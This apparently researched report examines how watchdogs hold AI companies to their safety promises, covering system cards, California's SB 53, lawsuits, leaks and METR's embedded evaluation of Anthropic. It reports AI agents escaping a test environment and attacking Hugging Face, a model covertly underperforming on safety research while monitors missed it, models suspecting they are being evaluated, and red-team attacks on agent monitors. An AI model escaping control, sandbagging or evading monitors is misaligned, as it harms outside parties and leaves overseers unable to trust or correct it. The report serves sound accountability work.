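Anthropic now records corrections openly, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, dated 17 February, has a change log. On 6 March Anthropic lowered the model's score on a web research test from 74.72% to 74.01%, after a better check for cheating found nine more answers reached by unintended means. The change is tiny and unrelated to any safety threshold, but a log like this lets a checker see what a company has revised without comparing saved copies of the document. The card also follows its summary of results on AI research ability with a section headed "Safety Level determination",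 so readers can at least find the conclusion next to the evidence. The list of tests, the summary and the determination together take up less than a page, and details of individual tests follow.

Anthropic also publishes plain-language summaries on its Transparency Hub, with references to the sections behind each figure. One reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 admitted to hidden changes in its code 96.2% of the time, about as often as Claude Opus 5.5. The comparison is easy to follow, but it is between two Claude models, much as Google compared Gemini models in 2025. Readers still need to know what rate would be too low.

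*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (May 2026) lists what an outsider would need to test common safety claims. To check a claim that a model refuses 99% of attempts to get around its safeguards, for example, an outsider would need the attempts, the rules for grading a response as a refusal, and the version of the model tested. Companies typically publish neither the attempts nor the grading rules. Publishing every successful attack would help attackers, but that doesn't justify withholding the grading rules.

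As cards become more detailed, readers could also mistake complete reporting for good testing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for organising published test results, includes a measure of how complete a developer's reporting is and warns that developers might present a high score as proof that their tests were good. A watchdog that grades cards with STREAM could mislead readers in the same way unless it publishes a separate judgment of whether the results support the company's conclusion.

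## Getting the company's answer and taking a finding further

A watchdog that thinks a company has broken a promise should ask the company about it before publishing. The watchdog should quote the rule and the passage that seems to break it, and ask for a fact. In February 2026 OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53, and in September it used the same word to Forlini about a different accusation. That word gave readers nothing to check. It would have been harder for OpenAI to say only that it was confident if the question had been "Which risk tier did you assign GPT-6 Astra for loss of control, and where did you publish it?"

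The most useful reply is a document the watchdog had missed, which either settles the matter or leaves only the complaint that the document was late. A company can also offer another reading of its rule, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex, and the watchdog should then publish both readings alongside the rule's text. Companies rarely concede in full. Jack Clark conceded in part over the White House commitments missing from Anthropic's page, promising a fix but denying that anything of substance had changed.

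It can pay to ask twice. As Gallagher reported, Google mentioned its additional evaluations of Deep Think only when the Midas Project followed up.

### Wording the allegation

A watchdog publishes its finding with the two texts, a snapshot of each, and the company's answer. It may also take the finding to a journalist, who can reach many more readers but may drop some of the qualifications.

Fortune had to adjust Nolan's article on GPT-5.3-Codex on the day it appeared. According to a note at the end, Fortune moved OpenAI's statement that it was complying with the law higher in the story and changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation. It also clarified that OpenAI had meant the note in its system card to explain wording it considered ambiguous. The headline now begins "OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim", and the article still sets out the Midas Project's case.

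Forlini's September headline also presents the charge as an allegation: it says "may have violated" and ends with "AI watchdog says". But readers have to open the article to find OpenAI's denial.

A watchdog can word its own posts the same way. It could write that OpenAI appears to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required, that OpenAI says the requirement did not apply, and that no authority has published a ruling. It could leave out the claim that OpenAI broke the law, which only a court can settle.

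Watchdogs should also correct their own mistakes with a dated note. Gallagher's mislabelled score for Grok 4.1 Thinking, for example, needs one. An uncorrected error misleads readers and gives the company an easy reason to dismiss the findings around it.

### What SB 53 requires

Since January 2026 a watchdog has also been able to tell California's Attorney General that a company may have broken SB 53. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Some duties apply to every developer of such a model, while others apply only to large developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

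| Duty | Who has it | What an outsider can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and comply with a safety framework | Large developers | The framework and the system card |
| Publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days | Large developers | Dated snapshots of the framework |
| Publish a report before or at the same time as deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | All frontier developers, though only large ones must summarise their risk assessments | The dates of the release and the report |
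| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | All frontier developers | Public statements and published test results |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about following the framework | Large developers | Public statements, the framework and the system card |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them | All frontier developers | Very little, since the reports are exempt from public records requests |

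Only large developers face the civil penalty, which depends on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. The law has no rule for counting violations. If leaving the twelve risk tiers out of OpenAI's system cards broke the law, it might count as twelve violations, as three (one for each release), or as one.

The voluntary promises set no deadline for reports, so Google could publish its Gemini 2.5 Pro card after the release without missing one. Under SB 53, a report published after deployment is late. Companies may still dispute whether a release counts as deployment, because giving a model to outsiders doesn't count if the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google's defence of its "experimental" release comes close to that exception, though the exception would be hard to apply to a model that anyone could use for free.

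The law may also have required OpenAI to publish its risk tiers. A large developer must publish a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments it conducts under its framework, and of their results. A tier for loss of control looks like such a result, since the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control and causing harm on a large enough scale. The definition doesn't mention manipulation, so the argument for publishing the manipulation tier is weaker. OpenAI could also argue that a summary of the results doesn't have to include the tiers.

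### From a text comparison to legal evidence

Before 2026, a company whose system card contradicted its framework risked little more than embarrassment. If a large developer does this now, the contradictory passages may be evidence that it broke the law. xAI released the coding model that exceeded its dishonesty limit four months before SB 53 took effect. If it had released the model in 2026 under the same framework, the Attorney General could have considered a case, provided xAI qualified as a large developer. Snapshots are also more valuable now, because they can show which version of a framework applied on the release date and whether the company justified a change in time.

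SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. OpenAI's argument that its rule was ambiguous might therefore excuse its statements about its compliance. But to determine whether OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards, a court would still have to interpret the rule.

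A watchdog's evidence would only be a starting point for a case. The Attorney General would have to show that the law covers the company and that the rule it allegedly broke comes from the framework it adopted under SB 53. The second requirement matters for Anthropic, which keeps its voluntary policy separate from that framework. An investigator may also be able to get material that a watchdog can't. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must keep the full versions for five years.

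Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. SB 53 gives the public no similar way to report that a company ignored its framework. A watchdog can write to the Attorney General, but it may never learn what happened to its complaint. When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex, the Attorney General's office said it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

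### Why the law may reward vague promises

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and internal use, but largely lets the company decide what to promise on each. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the requirement was basically to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". A company can therefore word its promises vaguely, which lowers its risk of being fined. Gallagher thinks Anthropic's compliance framework is already vague in this way, and that an auditor would probably find Anthropic had followed it because it "was designed to be easy to pass".

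Gallagher also argues that a $1 million fine does little to deter a company such as OpenAI, valued at $730 billion. This is in tension with the claim that the law pushes companies towards vagueness, because a fine too small to make a company keep a strict promise also gives it little reason to avoid making one. Bad publicity and the risk of other lawsuits may worry companies more. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the exception for statements made in good faith.

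Some policy experts think AI should be regulated lightly. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, has argued that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and twelve co-authors write that lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence, which lawmakers can use to write better rules later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Ziosi and her co-authors don't think SB 53 is enough by itself. They want California to get better at evaluating models and to make sure it learns enough about serious incidents.

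Ball, who was on the Carnegie report's advisory group, has since joined OpenAI, and one of the report's writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic. Their argument is still a good one against writing test scores into law, because a fixed score could be out of date within months, but it is less persuasive as a defence of vague promises. Lawmakers could require a company to name who makes the final decision and what test result would change it, without choosing the result themselves.

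Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards, but doesn't want the companies to write them either. The article points to American accounting, where a federal regulator oversees the independent nonprofit that sets the rules; AI has no equivalent body.

### What the authorities have done

As of 5 December 2026, no enforcement action under SB 53 is public. Attorney General Rob Bonta may be privately investigating the Midas Project's two allegations, but he has announced no penalty or ruling on either.

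California Attorney General Rob Bonta has used laws other than SB 53 against AI companies. In February, Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that he was building an AI accountability program while investigating xAI over nonconsensual sexually explicit images. On 16 November he sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its AI agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53.

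Part of Bonta's case resembles a watchdog's. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its experimental models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. But he also had evidence that no watchdog had, including what he describes as OpenAI's admission to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He still complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

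SB 53 might not have helped Bonta much in this case. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the attack, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considered this a mistake. Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury or if the incident fits another category. Legislators had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

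Private groups can't sue for SB 53's penalty either, but some are suing under another law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in November 2026, four nonprofits ask for court orders to change the conduct of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The complaint opens with reports of AI agents breaking into outside systems, a different kind of evidence from a mismatch between two documents.

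### Whether findings changed anything

The documented changes that followed a finding are few, and only one has a clear link to it.

| Finding | What the company did next | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project noticed in March 2025 that the White House commitments were missing from Anthropic's page | Anthropic restored them by 28 August 2025 | Good, since Clark promised a fix in reply to the group |
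| Stein-Perlman reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had not published GPT-4o's risk ratings by category | OpenAI published them five days later | Timing only |
| Nolan and Kahn reported on 9 April 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no system card | Google published one a week later | Weak, since Google had already said it was coming |

In all three cases the company published or restored a document. There is no documented case of a company delaying a release, adding a safeguard or repeating a test because of a watchdog's finding. Companies may take more care because they expect someone to check, but outsiders would have trouble seeing that.

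A company could also respond to a finding by weakening the rule. xAI later dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty from the relevant sections of its framework, though nothing public shows that AI Lab Watch's finding was the reason.

OpenAI made a larger public shift in August 2026, when it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) links the request to the attack on Hugging Face, so the shift doesn't count as a watchdog achievement.

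### Pressure on the watchdogs

A watchdog's work can depend heavily on one person. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025, about four months before the kind of mismatch he had found at xAI could become a legal matter. The Midas Project, which made both of the SB 53 allegations that Fortune reported, had only one full-time employee in late 2024. An enforcement case can take years, and a group that small may close before it ends.

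Critics also question whether advocates can judge companies fairly. The Midas Project campaigns for stronger rules, and its case looks better when companies seem to be breaking the existing ones. Gallagher's article moves from alleged violations to proposals for new institutions, so readers have to separate the findings from the argument. A log of alleged violations, such as the group's Watchtower, also doesn't show how many promises a company kept. Sceptical readers can check individual findings against published source texts, but those texts don't show whether the watchdog looked equally hard for evidence in the company's favour.

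In October 2025 Johnston disclosed that OpenAI had subpoenaed him and the Midas Project in its legal fight with Elon Musk, a co-founder who was suing to stop the company's restructuring. The Midas Project was not a party to the case. Johnston said OpenAI wanted information about the group's funding and its communications about the restructuring, including those with journalists and former OpenAI employees.

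Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly defended the company's subpoenas to nonprofits. He said several groups had campaigned against the restructuring after Musk sued, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with him. Johnston said Musk did not fund the Midas Project.

People can reasonably ask who funds a watchdog, especially one that publishes accusations. A demand for its messages with journalists and former employees goes well beyond funding and might discourage people from talking to the group. Whatever OpenAI's reasons for sending a subpoena, a small organisation also has to spend time on it and pay legal fees.

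## What public documents could not show

Some of what the public knows about how AI companies treat their safety promises came from former employees, journalists and the companies' own disclosures. These cases are a good test of document checking, because anyone can read what the company had published at the time and judge whether a careful reader could have found the problem.

| Case | Promise or rule | Public record at the time | How it came out | Could a document check have found it? |
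|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for safety research, 2023–24 | OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured | The pledge | Insiders spoke to a reporter | No, but a reader could have seen that the pledge gave no yearly amounts |
| OpenAI's exit agreements, up to 2024 | None | Nothing | A news site reported the terms | No |
| Test of GPT-4 in India, 2022 | A joint OpenAI and Microsoft safety board reviewed systems before release | Nothing, then a denial from Microsoft | Insiders spoke to reporters, and Microsoft later confirmed the test | No |
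| Safety tests of GPT-4o, 2024 | OpenAI's framework called for tests before release | A statement that no risk was above medium, then a system card | Insiders spoke to reporters | Only if OpenAI had published the dates of its tests |
| Biology filters at Anthropic, 2026 | Filters would block dangerous requests | Descriptions of the filters | Anthropic disclosed the fault | No |
| Escape from an OpenAI test environment, July 2026 | OpenAI would halt development of a model that reached "Critical" | A "High" rating for one model, and no system card for the unreleased one | OpenAI disclosed the incident | No, but critics could apply the framework afterwards |
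| Speed of AI research at Anthropic, August 2026 | An early-warning threshold for automated research | A public risk report | METR read the private version | No |

In most of these cases, the companies have confirmed at least part of what was reported. The exception is the 20% pledge, where the evidence comes from insiders. OpenAI confirmed the July incident but did not say whether its models had reached "Critical".

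### The 20% pledge and the exit agreements

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems far smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never got close to that share. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between quarterly budget meetings. OpenAI disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 members, in May 2024, and did not respond to Kahn's questions. Tech Brew reported that The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1% to 2%.

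No watchdog could have learned this from policies or system cards, because companies set each team's share of chips in internal budgets. But a careful reader could have noticed on the day OpenAI made the pledge that it didn't say how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team either. It might have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI was not yet behind when it disbanded the team, since the four years run until July 2027. Disbanding the team made that defence much harder to believe, though OpenAI could still argue that safety work elsewhere in the company counted. If a watchdog had asked in 2023 how much the team would get each year, it would have received a figure it could check or a refusal it could publish.

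Watchdogs had no promise to check in the case of OpenAI's exit agreements. According to Kahn, people leaving OpenAI had to sign a separation agreement that let the company take back their vested equity if they criticised it in public or acknowledged that the clause existed. After the news site Vox reported the terms, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and was changing the paperwork.

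The agreements also help explain why so little else came out. They bound the former employees best placed to correct the public record, and Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their equity or both.

### A test in India and a rushed launch

OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board to review AI systems before release. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet summarising the New Yorker's investigation, reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the board's clearance, although OpenAI had advised against it. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, told the New York Times that the tests had not involved GPT-4. Microsoft did not confirm that they had until after the New Yorker published its findings.

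A watchdog that asked Microsoft would have received a false answer. Shaw may have believed the answer, but it would still have misled the watchdog.

OpenAI's directors had the power to fire Altman, but they also had trouble finding out what the company had done because they depended on what he chose to tell them. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, recounts that Altman did not tell the board about the India test. It also says that he told directors in winter 2022 that the joint committee had approved three changes to GPT-4, but director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

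Accounts differ on how well OpenAI tested GPT-4o before launching it in May 2024. One insider told reporters that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. The same person said, "We basically failed at the process", which Futurism used as a headline. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company "didn't cut corners", according to The Decoder. A member of OpenAI's testing team said that the team had completed all the tests, but on a compressed schedule, which was "just not the best way to do it".

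OpenAI had also prepared for a bad result. According to the Sun Journal, its representative said managers had agreed in April to launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the evaluations turned up anything alarming. The team practised the tests in advance and booked human evaluators in several cities. These preparations make the launch look less reckless than the remark about the party does, but they don't refute the insider's account.

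The pressure on testers seems to have continued. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days. Some had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul text sets a minimum time for testing, so a company can cut a test from six months to six days without breaking either. Of the cases in the table, this one would be the easiest to make visible to watchdogs. If system cards gave the start and end dates of each test, readers could see when a company had shortened its testing.

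### Problems the companies disclosed

Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. In 2026 it disclosed that a setting meant only for internal use had stopped the filters from blocking anything in its contractors' chats. There were 133 million of these chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting also switched off logging, so messages that should have been flagged never reached a reviewer.

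Anthropic then had one of its models reread every message people had sent during the affected period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 were deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is reassuring, but Anthropic also conceded that before April 2026 someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

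Nobody could have found this by comparing documents, because a system card from that period would have described the filters as Anthropic believed them to be.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a stronger model that it had not released. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026), several experts argued that the models had reached "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised in the framework to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards and security controls strong enough for that level.

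Nathan Calvin of Encode said it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met the definition. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project also thought so on a plain reading, but he noted that the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and that it wasn't clear the models had shown they could exploit the most serious kinds. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether either model was Critical. It called the incident unprecedented and said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September, but that was a later model, so the rating doesn't settle the question.

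Johnston also connected the incident to the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI said the model did not require misalignment safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy. The models in the July incident reportedly worked on their own for days, so Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. That is a fair question about the newer models, but their autonomy doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex.

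A reader of the GPT-5.6 system card could not have foreseen any of this, and the unreleased model had no card. Still, the experts could ask OpenAI a precise question within days because the company had published the rule years earlier.

### Why the blind spots are built in

Companies usually publish a system card when they release a model, so a model that stays inside the company may never get one. The White House promise on safety reports also covers only public releases. But staff can use an unreleased model for months to write code and do research, and the July incident showed that such a model can harm people outside the company. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes an unreleased system called "Model 2". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 50.3%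 for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz could think of good reasons not to release it, such as it being too specialised or too dangerous, so holding it back is not suspicious in itself. However, outsiders can examine it only through what Anthropic chooses to publish.

Companies hide how they secure model weights for a different reason, which is that full details would help thieves. A theft may also stay secret for a long time, or the company may never notice it. Disclosure took months at METR, whose systems are smaller. At the end of August, it reported that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and had probed its systems in May (METR, 2026). It believes they reached no sensitive information. As of June, METR's public documents included no security update on either incident, because it had not yet written one.

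To judge a test's quality, a watchdog would need the questions, the model's answers and often access to the people who ran it. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be useful for assessing Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore based its judgment that the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It argued from that judgment that the risk from automated research was very low. Outsiders can see that the survey was small, but they can't ask the staff which tasks they had in mind, or how comfortable they would have been giving an answer that might slow the company down.

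Models often suspect they are being tested, a newer problem that even good elicitation doesn't solve. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model may behave better when it suspects a test than it would with real users. A system card could then mislead readers even if the company ran its tests honestly and reported every result.

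Companies rarely make their internal decisions and dissent public. A system card may record that a company's safety advisers approved a release, but not that two of them objected or that a manager had already fixed the launch date. Companies have decent reasons to keep such discussions private, since people speak more freely when they don't expect the press to quote them. Sometimes there isn't even a confidential document. The independent investigation into the allegations behind Altman's brief removal in 2023 ended without a written report, according to Tech Brew.

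A company also can't publish what it hasn't noticed, as with Anthropic's filters. METR's *Updates* page lists two exercises in 2026, each about three weeks long, in which outside testers attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents working inside the company. Both exercises found several new vulnerabilities. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its monitors had mostly missed GPT-6 Astra doing worse work on some safety research without saying so.

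Every method watchdogs use starts from a text. Watchdogs had no public promise to compare the India test with, because the joint safety board was an arrangement between two companies and the test took place before the White House commitments existed. OpenAI's exit terms also broke no published promise, although many people thought they were wrong.

### Why violation counts don't rank companies

A watchdog can find more when a company publishes more. The clearest contradiction between a framework and a system card, the dishonesty score of xAI's coding model, came to light because xAI had set a numerical limit and then published a score above it. A watchdog could have recorded only a missing result if xAI had withheld the score, and nothing at all if xAI had never set the limit.

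The same goes for Anthropic's filters. Anthropic got a headline about bioweapons after it looked for the damage, counted the transcripts and published the result. Another company could have had the same fault and drawn no headline because it never investigated.

Counting violations can distort comparisons between companies. If one company made 100 promises that outsiders could check and broke five, while another made ten and broke three, the first would have more violations but a lower rate, 5% compared with 30%. A third company that promised and published nothing would have no violations. Percentages are better than counts, but they don't measure safety either. A company can keep all its promises by making only easy ones, and a report published three weeks late counts the same as a safeguard that was never switched on.

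Leaks have their own bias. Five of the seven cases in the table concern OpenAI. OpenAI may well have broken more promises than its rivals, but it has also had a public leadership fight, a string of departures by safety researchers and heavy press coverage. The two Anthropic cases came to light because the company disclosed a fault or gave an evaluator access. None of the seven concerns Meta, xAI or DeepSeek, but this does not show that those three have behaved better.

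A fairer comparison would take one promise that several companies made and record whether each one published enough for anyone to check that it kept the promise. This would produce fewer striking numbers, but a company would no longer do better by publishing nothing.

### Insiders and incident reports

A company's employees can fill some of these gaps. Kahn's sources knew which requests for chips OpenAI had refused and which executive had relayed the refusals. In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees publicly warned about "a culture of recklessness and secrecy", in the words of the New York Times, quoted in NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

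Their accounts are harder for readers to test than a comparison of two texts. Kahn's sources all said that the team had received nothing close to 20%, but five said the shortage had worsened after the board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, while one said the team had faced it from the start. Former employees may also have grievances, and each saw only part of the company. An anonymous account is much stronger when several people give it independently or when the company confirms some of it, as Microsoft eventually did over India.

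Insider accounts and public documents work best together. The refused requests for chips mattered to the public because OpenAI had promised 20% in writing. Two watchdog groups combined the two kinds of evidence on a larger scale in The OpenAI Files, which also drew on legal documents, according to Fortune (2025). Each claim in such a collection needs a label showing which kind of evidence supports it.

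Incident reports can reveal faults in models that have no system card. Their main weakness is that someone has to notice the incident first. The reports that companies must send to California also stay out of public records, so watchdogs can't read them. A company's public account of an incident is more useful if outsiders can investigate the incident themselves. Days after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, METR published an outline of the questions an external investigation should answer, the access it might need and how it should share its findings. METR has since carried out a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in the Hugging Face incident.

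### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". The company explained that it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

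In *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, Neely (2026) reports that six METR staff members have joined the arrangement, with company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require redactions, but only in categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Neely's main reservation is that Anthropic still decides what falls into those categories.

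*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to block the review or redact any part of it. It did neither. But when a company can block reviews, readers who see only favourable ones can't tell whether it blocked unfavourable ones. In an earlier pilot, METR (2025) asked Anthropic to confirm the assumptions behind METR's judgment, but could not publish the answers.

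METR published its first major results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see roughly where the gaps are, but they can't redo the analysis.

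On the same day, METR showed that a public document can be accurate and still leave out something important. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence matched its best guess, but it did not show readers how close that estimate was to two. From numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

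In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A watchdog with only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

Reviewers with inside access can also give watchdogs something new to check. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, it had received a revised draft and wrote that it expected Anthropic to make similar changes to the public version. METR also described the differences between the two versions of its review. Anyone can check whether Anthropic made the changes by comparing the public versions of its report.

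A month before Anthropic announced the terms of the arrangement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to the company and too small to be a meaningful check, and that it depended on access Anthropic could withdraw at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff.

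The charge about METR's independence is only partly convincing. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. It has secured about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, so it shouldn't need Anthropic's money. It was also willing to question Anthropic's account of the threshold. Friendships could still make its staff more trusting than strangers would be, and readers have no way to measure that.

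Gyges makes a stronger case about size and authority. The November assessment took about fifteen interviews and the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, a small effort given how much there is to examine at the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal authority, while METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. Amodei also wants evaluators to verify that companies keep their safety commitments. The two November publications dealt with the pace of research and one section of a risk report, so evaluators would still need to check Anthropic's promises one by one.

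Inside access is also limited to the companies that allow it. For a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access and more editorial independence than evaluators had previously received, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR did not include xAI or DeepSeek among the participants it thanked.

The redactions have since led to a dispute with the British Parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying the omitted material could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called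 it a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He argued that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material, but not to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.
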